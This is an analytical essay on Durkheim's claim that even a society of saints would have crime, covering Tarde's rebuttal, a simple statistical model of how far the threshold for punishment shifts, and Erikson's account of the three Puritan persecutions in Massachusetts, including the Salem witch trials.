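# Durkheim's society of saints and the claim that every community keeps finding deviants

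## Durkheim's argument that a society of saints would still have crime

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) proposed the society of saints as a thought experiment in the third chapter of *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), his book on how sociology should work as a science. He asks the reader to picture a perfect monastery of exemplary people. Nobody there kills or steals, but small faults that outsiders readily forgive would cause the same scandal that crimes cause elsewhere. If the monks had the power to judge and punish, they would call those faults crimes and treat them as such. Durkheim meant the example to support his larger conclusion that a society without crime is impossible and that crime belongs to the healthy state of a society. He admitted that this conclusion had disconcerted him for a long time.

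The passage is only a few lines long, but it has become the usual starting point for the idea that a community will always find someone to treat as a deviant, however well its members behave. The American sociologist Kai Erikson relied on it in his 1966 study of Puritan Massachusetts. Readers often credit Durkheim with more than he wrote. His argument rests on a handful of premises, some much stronger than others, and a reader can accept some without accepting all of them.

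### What Durkheim meant by crime and by "normal"

Durkheim defined crime by the reaction to it, as an act that offends especially strong and definite feelings shared by the members of a society. *Définitions du crime et fonction du châtiment*, a reprinted extract from his earlier book *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), says that an observer can recognise a crime because society responds to it with a defined punishment. Durkheim used the term "collective conscience" for all the beliefs and feelings that the average members of a society share. (The French word *conscience* means both conscience and consciousness, and English translators have used both.) On this definition, no act is criminal in itself. Its gravity comes from the importance people attach to it, so the same act can be a crime in one place and bad manners in another.

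"Normal" is also a technical term, and much of the controversy over the chapter came from readers who took it as praise. Durkheim wanted a test of social health that did not depend on the politics of whoever applied it. He complained that believers see the decline of faith as a sickness while unbelievers see the surviving faith as one, and that socialists and orthodox economists disagree in the same way about capitalism. His own test was frequency. A social fact is normal for a given type of society at a given stage of development if it occurs in the average society of that type at that stage, and pathological otherwise. What is healthy in a mollusc need not be healthy in a vertebrate, and he thought the same held for different types of society.

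Durkheim added that, as a check, the sociologist should show that the fact follows from the general conditions of life in such societies, because in a period of transition a practice can survive everywhere out of habit after the conditions behind it have gone. A fact can pass both parts of the test without being pleasant or even useful. He remarks that childbirth would be better if it were less violent, but it cannot be. He makes a similar point about pain, which people are right to hate even though it is part of normal physiology. In the preface to *The Rules of Sociological Method* he added that punishing crime is as normal as crime itself, so nobody should take him for a defender of crime.

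Crime passes the frequency test, since every society Durkheim knew of contained people whose conduct brought punishment on them. He had described the criminal as a sort of parasite on society in *The Division of Labour*, but he withdrew the description in a footnote to the *Rules*. Kenneth Smith (2014), in *Durkheim on Crime and Punishment in The Rules of Sociological Method*, counts this among the very few occasions on which Durkheim admitted to changing his mind. Durkheim still had to complete the check by showing why crime has to exist, and he introduces the society of saints in that part of the chapter.

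### From murder to trivial faults

Murderers come from among the people who feel the least horror at bloodshed. For a society to have no murders, these people's horror must grow strong enough to outweigh whatever drives them to kill. Durkheim held that this extra strength could come only from the society around them, so the horror must grow in everybody, including the great majority who would never have killed anyone. Once the murders stop, it grows further, because people respect a rule more when nobody breaks it.

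Durkheim held that weak moral feelings are milder forms of strong ones, so one kind cannot grow stronger without the other. Theft and sharp practice with other people's belongings, for example, both offend respect for property, but theft offends it more, so people punish the thief and only censure the sharp dealer. If that respect grew until nobody was inclined to steal, people would also find some conduct intolerable that they used to shrug at, and some of it would become a crime. Durkheim's example is the dishonest contract, which in his day damaged a man's reputation or got him sued, and which the stricter society would prosecute. The monastery is the extreme case. Durkheim also compares this to a thoroughly upright man, who judges his own small lapses as severely as most people judge real offences.

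Durkheim argued that a society could not eliminate even trivial faults by strengthening every shared feeling, including the faint ones. People differ in heredity, physical surroundings and the influences that have worked on them; at the very least, each has a separate body and occupies a different place. Their consciences therefore differ, and some people will always depart from the common type. A society whose feelings are strong enough to keep these departures very small will, because of those same strong feelings, examine them more closely and treat them as seriously as other societies treat theft.

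Human differences guarantee that somebody in the monastery will behave worst, but not that the others will punish him. To show that they will, Durkheim needs their growing sensitivity to minor offences. That in turn requires two premises, that grave and trivial offences touch the same feeling and that only a stronger shared feeling can end murder. The second is doubtful, as his first critic noticed.

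The chapter offers one historical example. Durkheim wrote that violence against persons used to be more common because respect for individual dignity was weaker. As that respect grew, violence became rarer, and the penal code came to cover many acts it had previously left alone. A footnote lists these as calumny, insults, slander and deception. He gives no dates, statutes or counts. The account is plausible, but it attributes both the decline in violence and the punishment of insults to growing respect for persons. It therefore does not show that a community starts punishing insults because assaults have become rarer.

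Durkheim's lectures complicate the pairing a little. A full set of notes on his 1893 course in criminal sociology, taken by his nephew and student Marcel Mauss, turned up in 2018, and *La typologie des crimes dans les Leçons de sociologie criminelle de Durkheim* describes the classification in them. Durkheim put homicides in one class, which he called altruistic, and insults in another, the alcoholic, along with assaults. Thefts and vagrancy make up a third class, and he called a fourth anomic. The scheme anticipates the types in his later book on suicide, so it presumably sorts crimes by their causes rather than by the feelings they offend, and doesn't flatly contradict his argument about the society of saints. Still, it separates insults from murder a year before he made that argument.

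Durkheim argued that crime is useful as well as unavoidable. Its usefulness is usually indirect and comes from the conditions that allow it. Morality has to change when the conditions of life change, and it can do so only if the feelings behind it are moderate, because very strong feelings would resist change. A society without any crime would need feelings more intense than any in history, and nobody in it would dare to challenge them. A society that gives idealists room to rise above the morality of their time must therefore also give criminals room to fall below it. More rarely, crime is directly useful because it helps prepare a new morality. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim says that his condemnation was entirely just. But his crime, independence of thought, helped to prepare a morality that the Athenians had come to need because their traditions no longer fitted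 the way they lived. Medieval heretics similarly helped to prepare the freedom of thought that Durkheim's own contemporaries enjoyed.

The Socrates example is good evidence that some acts turn out well even though a society is right, by its own standards, to call them crimes. It is very little evidence about burglary. For ordinary crime, Durkheim has only the indirect argument that a society loose enough to permit a Socrates will also produce burglars.

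### Four claims, of which Durkheim makes two

Later writers have drawn at least four different claims from these pages, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Durkheim makes the universality claim, that every society treats some conduct as crime, without qualification. He also makes the shifting-threshold claim, that when conduct improves, people start punishing lesser faults they used to tolerate. The monastery illustrates this second claim. He writes that *some* of the lesser faults will become crimes, but he never says how many, or how many people will commit them.

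The constancy claim goes much further, holding that the share of people whom a community treats as deviant stays about the same over time. Durkheim does not make this claim, and several things he says are hard to reconcile with it. He reports that crime in France had risen by about 300 per cent since the beginning of the nineteenth century. He also accepts that a society can have too much crime, and that the excess is morbid. English readers can miss this because the later translation has errors in this passage. It prints "normal forms" of crime where the sense requires "abnormal", and it gives the normal level as one that crime must not reach. The passage is correct in an older English translation of *The Rules of Sociological Method* and in the French, reprinted as *Le crime, phénomène normal*, where crime is normal provided that it reaches and does not exceed (*atteigne et ne dépasse pas*)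 a certain level for each type of society. In a later note in the *Rules*, Durkheim adds that the nineteenth-century rise in crime was, in general, pathological.

Durkheim also thought a crime rate could be too low. He believed that a fall well below the usual level always accompanied some social disturbance, so it was nothing to celebrate. His example is assault, which is rarest in times of scarcity. This belief in a proper level of crime is as close as he comes to saying that the rate is constant, but a rate can have a proper level and still vary. He later compared the crime rate to the death rate, which has a normal level but can rise in an epidemic.

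The remaining claim, about boundaries, is that communities learn and restate who they are by punishing deviants, and do so most when their identity is in doubt. Durkheim's work contains the beginnings of the first half of this claim. In *The Division of Labour* he argued that punishment works chiefly on honest people, by keeping their shared feelings alive, and in the preface to the *Rules* he said that a society with no system of punishment would lack the moral likeness that holds a society together. But in the chapter that mentions the society of saints, he says only that if crime is not a disease, punishment cannot be its cure, and that we must look elsewhere for punishment's true function. The chapter does not discuss boundaries or identity crises that bring on waves of punishment, which are Erikson's ideas.

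### How far does the line move?

An example with invented numbers shows how far the shifting-threshold claim is from the constancy claim. Suppose each person in a community of 1,000 has a score for bad conduct, and the scores follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and few very good or very bad. The community punishes everyone whose score is above a certain line. At first these are the worst 35 people, which puts the line 1.81 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Then everyone's conduct improves by one standard deviation. If the community lowers the line by *m* standard deviations in response, the share of people above it is 1 − Φ(2.81 − *m*), where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point.

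| How far the line moves | Its height above the new average | People punished per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it was | 2.81 | 2 or 3 |
| Half as far as conduct improved | 2.31 | 10 |
| As far as conduct improved | 1.81 | 35 |
| One and a half times as far | 1.31 | 95 |

Durkheim's argument rules out only the row of the table in which the line stays fixed. It fits every other row, including the one in which better conduct leads to nearly three times as much punishment, so nobody can tell from the argument alone which row to expect. The row in which the line moves half as far seems the most instructive. That community has become stricter in the way Durkheim described, because it now punishes acts it used to let pass, yet it punishes fewer than a third as many people as before.

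The model makes the constancy claim look more plausible by assuming that everybody improves by the same amount. Durkheim's mechanism should improve the worst people most, because the shared feeling had not reached them before, and so make the members of the community more alike. Suppose that the spread of conduct halves while the average improves by one original standard deviation. If the line between acceptable and deviant conduct moves as far as the average did, it now catches only one or two people in 10,000. To keep catching 35 in 1,000, the community would have to become sensitive enough to move the line 1.9 original standard deviations, nearly twice as far as average conduct improved.

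Small communities are also a problem for the claim that every community finds deviants. In a monastery of fifty, even if the line between acceptable and deviant conduct moves the whole way, fewer than two monks on average will fall on the wrong side of it, and there is about a one in six chance that none will. The monks could avoid this by always punishing whoever behaves worst, however good that monk is, but that would amount to a quota, which Durkheim never proposes.

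### Tarde's criticism and Durkheim's reply

The chapter first appeared as an article in the *Revue philosophique* in 1894, and Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904) replied within months. Tarde explained social life by imitation between individuals and had just become head of judicial statistics at the French Ministry of Justice. According to Pinheiro Filho and Machado (2017), who introduce both men's texts in *Crime e castigo*, he was then better known in France than Durkheim. He later supplied Durkheim with the figures for the book on suicide, which suggests the quarrel was not too bitter.

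In *Criminalidad y salud social* (the Spanish version of his 1895 article), Tarde began by observing that judges and juries were growing more lenient every year, so there was little danger of their punishing trifles too severely. They downgraded crimes to lesser offences, turned lesser offences into civil matters, and acquitted where they could. A theft that then drew a fine of sixteen francs would have sent the thief to the gallows in the same town 150 years earlier.

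Tarde then addressed the thought experiment directly. He thought that if grave crime really did vanish, society would lose the habit of punishing. If someone did commit a rare serious offence, the others would simply throw him out, as honest card players throw out a cheat, without bothering to apply the law. Judges would take even less notice of small and harmless faults. Only public opinion would become more exacting, and Tarde saw no harm in that.

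Tarde argued, contrary to Durkheim's prediction, that even public opinion might relax as wrongdoing disappeared. Where adultery is unknown, nobody needs to police conversation between men and women. Tarde claimed that relations between the sexes were freest in the circles where they were safest, in America or in England, and that if modest language ever vanished from the earth, its last refuge would be the drawing room of a woman with a doubtful reputation. Similarly, if there were no fraud in business, people would grow less suspicious of slightly risky ventures. He had also observed that when some kind of crime spreads alarmingly fast, honest people often react with exaggerated severity.

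In his reply, which the journal printed in the same volume, Durkheim complained that Tarde had attributed claims to him that he had never made. He had never called the increase in crime normal. Nor had he said that crime was useful because it protected people from an over-strict conscience, or that such strictness would be bad, since that depends on the society. He had argued, as a matter of fact, that if conscience became strong enough to abolish all present crimes, it would judge more severely what it had judged leniently before, and criminality would disappear in one form and return in another. This argument commits him to the return of crime, but not to the return of the same amount.

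Durkheim had a real answer to the objection about the sixteen francs. He distinguished between making an act a crime and punishing it heavily. As sympathy for human beings in general grows, he argued, people become sensitive to slight injuries they once ignored, and they begin to punish them. But punishment also injures a human being, so the same sympathy makes people reluctant to punish harshly. The list of crimes can therefore lengthen while the penalties become milder, which means that milder sentences are not evidence against the shifting-threshold claim.

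Durkheim's reply is much weaker against the rest of Tarde's case. He never mentions the card players, the drawing rooms or the unsuspicious businessmen, though these examples suggest a rival account of why people mind small faults. On Durkheim's account, a small fault offends in itself because it is a milder form of a grave one, whereas on Tarde's, people mind it mostly as a warning. A flirtation alarms people where it tends to lead to adultery, but they can let it go where it leads to nothing. If small faults mostly offend in themselves, a safer society should grow stricter about them, but if they mostly serve as warnings, it should grow more relaxed. There are probably offences of both kinds. A broken vow of silence threatens nobody with anything worse, whereas a man who tries car doors at night is alarming almost entirely because of what he may do next. Neither Durkheim nor Tarde offered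 any way to tell what proportion of offences are of each kind.

Tarde also questioned whether ending crime requires stronger feelings. He thought a radical and energetic reform of the courts and prisons would be enough to clear a state of its criminals, without making everyone think and feel alike. Crime breaks only the most elementary and least disputed rules of morality, so people could agree to enforce these strictly and still differ as much as ever in everything else. Durkheim did not address the point about courts and prisons. He responded instead to Tarde's nearby remark that people had once thought the end of slavery impossible too, and answered that slavery was not a crime. The point he passed over challenges the basis of his derivation. If people refrain from murder because they expect to be caught, their conduct improves but their horror of bloodshed need not change, so nothing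 moves the model's line down towards insults. Durkheim's conclusion therefore holds only for societies that improve because their members come to feel more strongly.

Much of the remaining exchange concerns whether crime should be called "normal", and has less to do with the saints. Tarde objected that frequency is a poor test of health, since the average French person at the beginning of the century could not read or write, and by that measure learning would have been abnormal. He denied that crime and genius spring from the same source, citing Alphonse de Candolle's finding that scientific talent appeared most often in homes with strict, old-fashioned morals. He also reported that crime in England had fallen by 10 to 12 per cent in ten years, and remarked sarcastically that by Durkheim's reasoning England's health must be failing. Durkheim did not answer the point about England. On genius,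 he replied that he had never equated it with crime. He had said only that a society which permits variation gets both, and his examples of useful criminals had been Socrates and the heretics. He argued that to refute him, Tarde would have to show how anyone could change a morality without breaking it. Durkheim thought this close to impossible, because new rules displace old ones and the great moral reformers had all condemned the morality of their day and been condemned by it in return.

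Durkheim added an argument that the book does not contain in this form. Morality is one social function among others, and it can take up too much of a society's energy. A nation with too much respect for life could not fight the wars that he considered necessary in the Europe of 1895. Too strong a sense of individual dignity would make military discipline impossible, and too much pity for animals would rule out vivisection, which would harm science. So the authority of conscience must have limits, and where it has limits somebody will sometimes override it. This may be true of France at the time, but it does not apply to the monastery, which has no need for war or vivisection. The argument also suggests that Durkheim did not expect a society of saints to exist.

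### Scandal, forgiveness and touchiness

A reader can accept every step of Durkheim's argument and still object that it shows only that saints would have scandals, not crimes. Tarde came close to this objection when he left strictness to public opinion. The objection is awkward for Durkheim because he himself distinguishes the thief from the sharp dealer by the fact that people punish the first and censure the second. He knew that a scandal is not yet a crime, so he made his claim about the monastery conditional, saying that the saints will treat small faults as crimes if they have the power to judge and punish. He would presumably add, from the preface, that systems of punishment are as universal as crime. But every society he had in view also had thieves and killers to deal with, so their courts are no evidence of whether people who had never needed a court would set one up to handle lateness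 at prayers. Real monasteries did have superiors and penances, so they meet Durkheim's condition, but in that case the argument assumes a system of punishment rather than showing that one would arise. One can stretch "crime" to cover cold looks and lost privileges, but the claim that crime is universal then becomes very hard to refute and uninteresting.

Saints might also forgive, since mercy is one of the qualities people admire in them. Forgiving someone presupposes that he has done wrong, so a merciful monastery could still treat many small acts as faults, and Durkheim's point about sensitivity would survive. His point about punishment is harder to defend because of his own reply to Tarde. There he says that growing sympathy makes people condemn more acts but also, by a kind of compensation, restrains the penalties. He does not say why the penalties should not disappear altogether. If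 sympathy were as strong as the thought experiment requires, the saints might notice every unkind word but feel too much sympathy to punish anyone for it. Durkheim's general answer is that a society without repression would not have enough moral likeness to exist. That answer seems weakest for saints, because their community has more moral likeness than any other, and by his own account has it before anyone is punished.

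I think the most damaging objection to Durkheim's derivation is that a feeling can be intense without being easily provoked. Someone can find murder unthinkable and hardly notice rudeness. Durkheim's premise that weak moral feelings are diluted strong ones rules this out. He argues for the premise from property, where it is most convincing, because theft and sharp practice both take what belongs to someone else and are easy to place on a single scale. Violence is different. When Durkheim explains how murder would end, the feeling that has to grow is horror of bloodshed, but in his historical example the feeling that has grown is respect for individual dignity. Insult and slander are plainly weaker offences against dignity, but they are not weaker forms of bloodshed, so a society could come to feel much more horror at killing and still tolerate slander as much as before. Men who fought duels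 over insults were the opposite, easily offended but without much horror of bloodshed. Durkheim could fairly answer that the duellist cared about his own rank and not about persons as such. But he would then need to explain which feelings rise together and which do not, and the chapter offers only the property case.

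## Three persecutions in Puritan Massachusetts

The English Puritans who settled Massachusetts Bay from 1630 called themselves saints. They believed that God had already chosen the people he would save, and they admitted to their churches only those who showed convincing signs of being among them. Only male church members could vote. Their colony was much less peaceful than Durkheim's monastery. In its first sixty-odd years, its courts banished Anne Hutchinson for her religious opinions, hanged four Quakers, and hanged nineteen people as witches.

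Kai Erikson (1931–2025) argued in *Wayward Puritans* (1966) that these persecutions had a common cause. Each broke out when the colonists had become unsure what set them apart from everybody else, and they were trying to find out by punishing people. Durkheim had held that punishment works chiefly on honest people. Erikson added that it teaches them what distinguishes their community, and predicted that they will need this lesson most when they are unsure of the answer.

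In *Wayward Puritans*, Erikson interprets more than he tests. He treats the colony as an example of human life everywhere, and he describes his hypotheses as tentative suppositions that might make sense of the facts. After his death, his colleagues Brown, Edelstein and Kroll-Smith wrote in *In Memoriam* that his scholarship read like extended essays in a literary magazine. They meant it as praise, and the book deserves it, but such good prose makes it easy to miss how few outcomes the argument rules out.

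### How a community learns its limits

Erikson defined deviance as conduct that a group finds dangerous, embarrassing or irritating enough to punish with special sanctions. Like Durkheim's definition of crime, this depends entirely on how others react to the conduct, but it is broader. It covers the neighbour whom a village ostracises and the patient whom doctors commit to an asylum, and Erikson meant it to apply to families and nations as well as towns.

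In Erikson's account, a community occupies a place in "cultural space" as well as on the map. People can behave in a great many ways, and each community keeps to a small part of that range. Its members need to know where that part ends, which is hard to explain in words. He remarks that most people can distinguish theft from legitimate business, though few have ever seen a statute on theft. They learned the difference from cases in which a court convicted someone.

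People therefore learn a community's limits partly through trials, excommunications, courts-martial and even psychiatric case conferences. In each, officials whose job is to stop deviance confront a person who has gone too far, and the audience sees what the community will not allow. The lesson has to be repeated because leaders and neighbours change, and children grow up who never saw the earlier trials. Erikson noticed that governments stopped punishing people in the market place at about the time newspapers began to reach a mass readership, and that newspapers devote much of their space to crime. He allowed that the timing might be a coincidence.

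Erikson considers whether communities produce deviants because deviants are useful to them. He points out that prisons are notoriously bad at reforming people, and that societies mark a man as a criminal with the elaborate ceremony of a trial but have no ceremony to end that status. Because Western societies have tolerated this for centuries, he suspects that a steady supply of offenders contributes something to their survival, but he stops short of calling deviance functional. He was right to do so, because many bad arrangements last for centuries when nobody knows how to fix them or the people they hurt have no say.

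The theory also addresses which kinds of deviance a community gets. Erikson observes that the thief and his victim both care about property, and that the heretic and the inquisitor are absorbed in the same religious mysteries. Deviance therefore turns up where people most fear it, partly because a community looks harder for threatening conduct and punishes such conduct more severely. The alarm also attracts people who want to defy the community on what it cares about. Cotton Mather, a Boston minister who wrote about the Salem trials, was struck by reports that the witches had organised themselves like Congregational churches, with their own baptism, communion supper and officers.

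Erikson says he need not yet distinguish between these two sources of deviance, but the difference matters a good deal to the claim that every community will find deviants. If alarm mainly attracts offenders, a community can lose most of them by calming down. But people can probably always find deviance if the main effect of alarm is to make them look harder at what their neighbours were already doing.

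Durkheim had seen before Erikson that a scandal draws people together. He described the inhabitants of a small town stopping each other in the street to share their indignation. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in "The Psychology of Punitive Justice" (1918) that hostility to the lawbreaker unites citizens whose interests otherwise diverge, but also stops them from understanding why people commit crimes. Erikson first presented his own version of the argument in "The Functions of Deviance in Groups" (1959), which he wrote with Robert Dentler. They drew on observations of Quaker work camps and army training squads, and proposed that groups induce and sustain deviance, that deviants help keep a group stable, and that groups therefore resist losing them.

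That last proposition fits a squad that covers for its oddest recruit, but it fits Massachusetts poorly, because the colony banished Hutchinson and sent the first Quakers away by ship. By 1966 Erikson was in effect arguing that a community benefits from confronting the deviant rather than from keeping him, so it could confront him once, expel him, and still benefit.

Erikson expects such confrontations to multiply during a "boundary crisis", when a community's sense of its own limits is unsettled. A shift of power inside the group or a new adversary outside it can cause one. A "crime wave" then follows, his term for a burst of alarm and publicity, whether or not offences increase. The crisis can concern an existing boundary. In his example, the line between democracy and communism suddenly became more important to Americans after the Second World War than the line between democracy and fascism.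 He thinks the investigations of the McCarthy years were partly an attempt to find out where that line was.

### Anne Hutchinson and the ministers

Anne Hutchinson had followed the preacher John Cotton from England to Boston. As many as eighty people at a time came to her house to discuss the week's sermon. By 1636 most of the Boston church had come to agree with her that only two ministers in the colony, Cotton and her relative by marriage John Wheelwright, taught a "covenant of grace", in which God saves whom he chooses and nobody can earn salvation. She thought the other ministers taught a "covenant of works", in which people could earn salvation by good conduct. This was a serious insult, because Protestants accused the Catholic Church of teaching the same thing.

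Hutchinson's doctrine had been respectable in England, where Puritans used it against the bishops, but in Massachusetts the Puritans were the government. Their ministers had to judge who was truly converted and so, in effect, who could vote. They had begun to treat orderly conduct as a sign of grace, though never as a way of earning it. If God dealt with each soul directly, nobody needed a minister's approval. Erikson thinks this was the boundary in doubt. A movement that had begun in private conviction now depended on obedience, and its members had no words for the change. Hutchinson's opponents called her party Antinomians (from the Greek for "against law"), after some German heretics of the previous century.

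The magistrates moved slowly at first because the governor, Henry Vane, supported Hutchinson. Early in 1637 they convicted Wheelwright of contempt and sedition for a sermon. They held that year's election outside Boston, and voters replaced Vane with John Winthrop, a former governor. The General Court, which was both legislature and court, then barred newcomers from staying longer than three weeks without a magistrate's permission, to stop sympathisers from England joining her. A synod of ministers sat for twenty-four days and listed eighty-two unsafe opinions. In November the Court banished Hutchinson and Wheelwright, took the vote from eight of their supporters, dismissed two Boston deputies and disarmed seventy-five people.

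The trial transcript supports Erikson better than anything else in the episode. Hutchinson kept asking for the charge, and Winthrop, who was both judge and prosecutor, could offer little more than a breach of the commandment to honour one's father and mother. The court had no recognised heresy to convict her of until the second day, when she volunteered that God spoke to her by immediate revelation. When she asked why she was banished, Winthrop replied, "Say no more, the court knows wherefore and is satisfied." Erikson concludes that the court used the sentence of banishment as a substitute for defining her offence, which nobody could do.

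Four months later, after her party had collapsed and Cotton had changed sides, the Boston church tried her again. The clergy's official purpose was to bring her to repentance, but when she began to admit her errors, they decided that she was lying and excommunicated her for it. Erikson regards the whole proceeding as ritual, and the clergy's refusal to believe her suggests that they wanted to make an example of her more than they wanted her to repent.

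But most of the story also makes sense as a fight for power. Thomas Dudley, the deputy governor, told the court that Hutchinson had "a potent party in the country" and had disparaged its ministers. Boston men had refused to serve in a war against the Pequot Indians because they disapproved of their chaplain's theology. Many governments would exile the leader of such a faction, whether or not their citizens were unsure of their shared identity. Erikson calls the case largely political. He would answer that Hutchinson gained a party only because the colonists were ready to listen to her. That is fair, but people can be ready for a new preacher without doubting their whole community's identity.

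The trial is also hard to reconcile with the idea that trials show people where the line runs. Winthrop thought at the time that few could see where the difference lay, and sixty years later Mather reported the belief that multitudes on both sides never understood it to their dying hour. Erikson quotes both men and argues that the verdict marked the line without explaining it. He may be right, since the colonists presumably learned at least to be careful about calling their ministers unfit. Breen (2001), in *Transgressing the bounds*, argues that the controversy both reflected and fostered larger questions of identity, which persisted in Puritan New England. That supports Erikson's account of what the quarrel was about, but it makes it harder to believe that the verdict settled much.

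### The Quakers

Winthrop died in 1649 and Cotton in 1652. Meanwhile the English Puritans had won a civil war against their king, and the soldiers of Oliver Cromwell's army had come home willing to tolerate almost any religious opinion. The colonists had crossed the Atlantic to set an example for England, but the English had lost interest in it. Erikson thinks that intolerance was by then almost the only thing that distinguished New England's Puritans from England's, and that this is why they made a public show of it.

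The Quakers, a new English movement, believed that an "inner light" guides each person, so clergy are unnecessary. The first two to reach Boston, in 1656, were middle-aged housewives. Although the colony did not yet have a law against Quakers, the authorities arrested the women before they could leave the ship, stripped them to look for marks of witchcraft, and burned their books. They eventually shipped the women to Barbados with eight or nine other Quakers who had followed them.

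Massachusetts soon passed several laws against Quakers. The first, in October 1656, prescribed fines and whipping. A year later the General Court ordered that a male Quaker who returned after punishment should lose an ear, and on a second return the other ear. For a third offence, the penalty for both men and women was a hot iron through the tongue. Three people lost an ear. In 1658 the Court banished Quakers on pain of death. It hanged four who came back: William Robinson and Marmaduke Stevenson in 1659, Mary Dyer in 1660 and William Leddra in 1661. Dyer had once been a loyal follower of Hutchinson. The magistrates had reprieved her on the scaffold when Robinson and Stevenson were hanged, but she returned the next year.

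By the time of Leddra's death, so many Quakers could legally be hanged that the Court became afraid to continue. It passed a new law under which constables whipped Quakers from town to town until they were out of the colony. In a letter late in 1661, Charles II forbade the Court to hang Quakers or punish them physically. Constables could still whip them as vagabonds, but the persecution had weakened. In 1665, again on the king's orders, the colony repealed the laws that confined the vote to church members. Much of the detail about the floggings comes from George Bishop, an English Quaker writing in anger, though Erikson found his account essentially accurate wherever it could be checked against other documents.

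The magistrates showed very little curiosity about what Quakers believed. They identified Quakers by whether they said "thee" and refused to take off their hats in front of officials. When one prisoner asked what made the court think he was a Quaker, the magistrate Simon Bradstreet answered that he had come in with his hat on. Major General Dennison, another member of the court, was franker, telling a group of Quakers from Salem that the two sides could not live together and that for the present the court held the power. Dennison, who was himself enforcing the boundary, came close to stating Erikson's boundary claim directly.

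When a court started a prosecution over a hat, the magistrates were alarmed because they took the hat as a sign that its owner rejected their authority and would not share in the colony's common life. Nothing suggests that they had become touchier about hats because graver offences had disappeared, the way people would in Durkheim's monastery. Their reaction fits Tarde's view better than Durkheim's, since Tarde held that people mind small faults as warnings of something worse.

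Rhode Island, founded by exiles from Massachusetts, refused to punish Quakers. Its government wrote to Boston in 1657 that Quakers least liked to come to places where people opposed them only with argument, and that they won more followers by suffering than by doctrine. Erikson infers that the movement drew strength from its enemies' cruelty and could not easily survive without it. He is probably right about the martyrs, some of whom walked back into Boston under sentence of death. Persecution did bring Massachusetts more people who would defy its courts. But he is wrong about the movement as a whole. Quakers flourished in Rhode Island without being persecuted, and by the 1670s its voters were electing Quaker governors.

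The colonists' uncertainty about themselves explains the treatment of the first two women better than it explains the hangings. Once the Court had threatened a penalty and the Quakers had ignored it, the magistrates had to back down or go further, and they repeatedly went further. Officials in a self-confident colony could have done the same. Massachusetts had also been intolerant from early on. It banished the preacher Roger Williams in 1635, when England's Puritans had no power to tolerate anybody, so it can hardly have been reacting to their tolerance. The hangings did not leave the colony with a firmer boundary either. The king stopped them, and Erikson himself considers the episode a defeat, after which toleration gradually became part of New England life.

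### The Salem witch trials

Early in 1692 several girls in Salem Village began to scream, fall into convulsions and bark like dogs. The local doctor decided that somebody had bewitched them. When adults pressed them for names, the girls accused three women: Tituba, a slave in the minister's house; Sarah Good, who begged from her neighbours and muttered threats at them; and Sarah Osburne, who had caused a scandal by living with her future husband before their wedding. Tituba confessed and said that many others in the colony were part of a conspiracy. Accusers soon named Good's five-year-old daughter, a minister named George Burroughs, and Rebecca Nurse, a bedridden old woman known for her piety. On a visit to Andover, where they knew nobody, the girls accused more than fifty people of witchcraft in a few hours.

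The prosecution relied mainly on "spectral" evidence. A girl would report that the shape of the accused was tormenting her, and the court assumed that the Devil could not take on an innocent person's shape. A special court that began work in June hanged nineteen people. One man died under a pile of stones for refusing to plead, and at least two prisoners died in jail. The court acquitted nobody it tried but hanged nobody who confessed, so an innocent defendant had the best chance of surviving by confessing falsely.

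In October the governor, Sir William Phips, dissolved the special court. About 150 people were still in custody, and some 200 more stood accused. By then the girls had accused Phips's wife and Samuel Willard, who ran Harvard College, and leading men had begun to question spectral evidence. A new court gave it little weight and acquitted forty-nine of the first fifty-two defendants. Phips reprieved those who had been condemned but not yet hanged, then emptied the jails and pardoned the rest.

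Erikson asks why the Massachusetts witch-hunt happened in 1692. England's worst witch-hunts had come during its civil war half a century earlier, and Massachusetts had stayed calm then. He counts five or six executions for witchcraft in all New England before 1692. In 1672 a man told the Essex County court that he was familiar with the Devil, and the judges fined him for lying.

Erikson argues that by 1692 the colonists had lost everything they used to measure themselves against. The Crown had annulled the charter that gave the colony its legal existence and had sent an Anglican governor. Bostonians had put him in chains in 1689, and they were still waiting to hear what sort of government would follow. The international Puritan movement that the colonists had hoped to lead had broken up into sects. They had prospered by their own efforts, which was hard to reconcile with their belief in human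 helplessness. The forest around them had receded, along with its wild animals and hostile Indians. Erikson suggests that they replaced it with an invisible wilderness full of spectres, and came to see the Devil at work in their own community once they could no longer find him outside it.

The passage is well written, but part of it is false, because Massachusetts was at war. Abenaki Indians, with French support, had been attacking English settlements in Maine since the late 1680s. In January 1692, around the time the girls' fits began, they killed or captured more than a hundred people at York, about fifty miles up the coast from Salem. Erikson himself quotes at length Mather's list of the Devil's attacks on New England, which includes the killing of many hundreds of settlers by Indians.

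New England was also less calm before 1692 than Erikson's figure for executions suggests. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books puts the number at nearly 20, three or four times his. The historian John Demos wrote a book, also reviewed there, about how widespread witches were in New England before Salem. Salem still stands out because earlier accusers had usually picked on obscure and isolated people, and the accusations had not spread to a whole community. But the fear of witches already existed, so an explanation of 1692 has to show why it spread so far.

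Harvard Magazine's *The Salem Witch Trials* counts at least a dozen major studies of the trials since the mid-1960s, each from a different angle. Paul Boyer and Stephen Nissenbaum, in *Salem Possessed* (1974), mapped where the participants lived and traced their property and quarrels. The accusers tended to live in the west of Salem Village and to support its minister, Samuel Parris. The accused and their defenders tended to live in the east, nearer the town of Salem and its trade. Carol Karlsen, in *The Devil in the Shape of a Woman* (1987), looked at accusations across colonial New England and found that women without brothers or sons were especially vulnerable. Such women stood to inherit property that would normally have gone to men.

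Mary Beth Norton, in *In the Devil's Snare* (2002), connected the trials with the war. Several accusers were refugees from Maine, where Burroughs had been a minister. Some judges shared responsibility for the colony's failed defence of the frontier, which gave them a motive for blaming the Devil. *Coming to Terms with the Salem Witch Trials* similarly describes accusers who combined their terror of Indians and French Catholics with a new fear of subversion from within, mostly by elderly women.

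Only some of these accounts compete with Erikson's. Karlsen, Boyer and Nissenbaum mainly explain whom the accusers chose, which he hardly attempts. The inheritance customs Karlsen points to did not change in 1692, so they cannot explain why the trials began then. Boyer and Nissenbaum explain the timing somewhat better, since the quarrel over Parris had come to a head late in 1691, but a village quarrel does not explain fifty accused witches in Andover. Norton's account is the serious rival, because the war can explain both the date and the panic over a wide area, and because people in the courtroom had personal links to the frontier.

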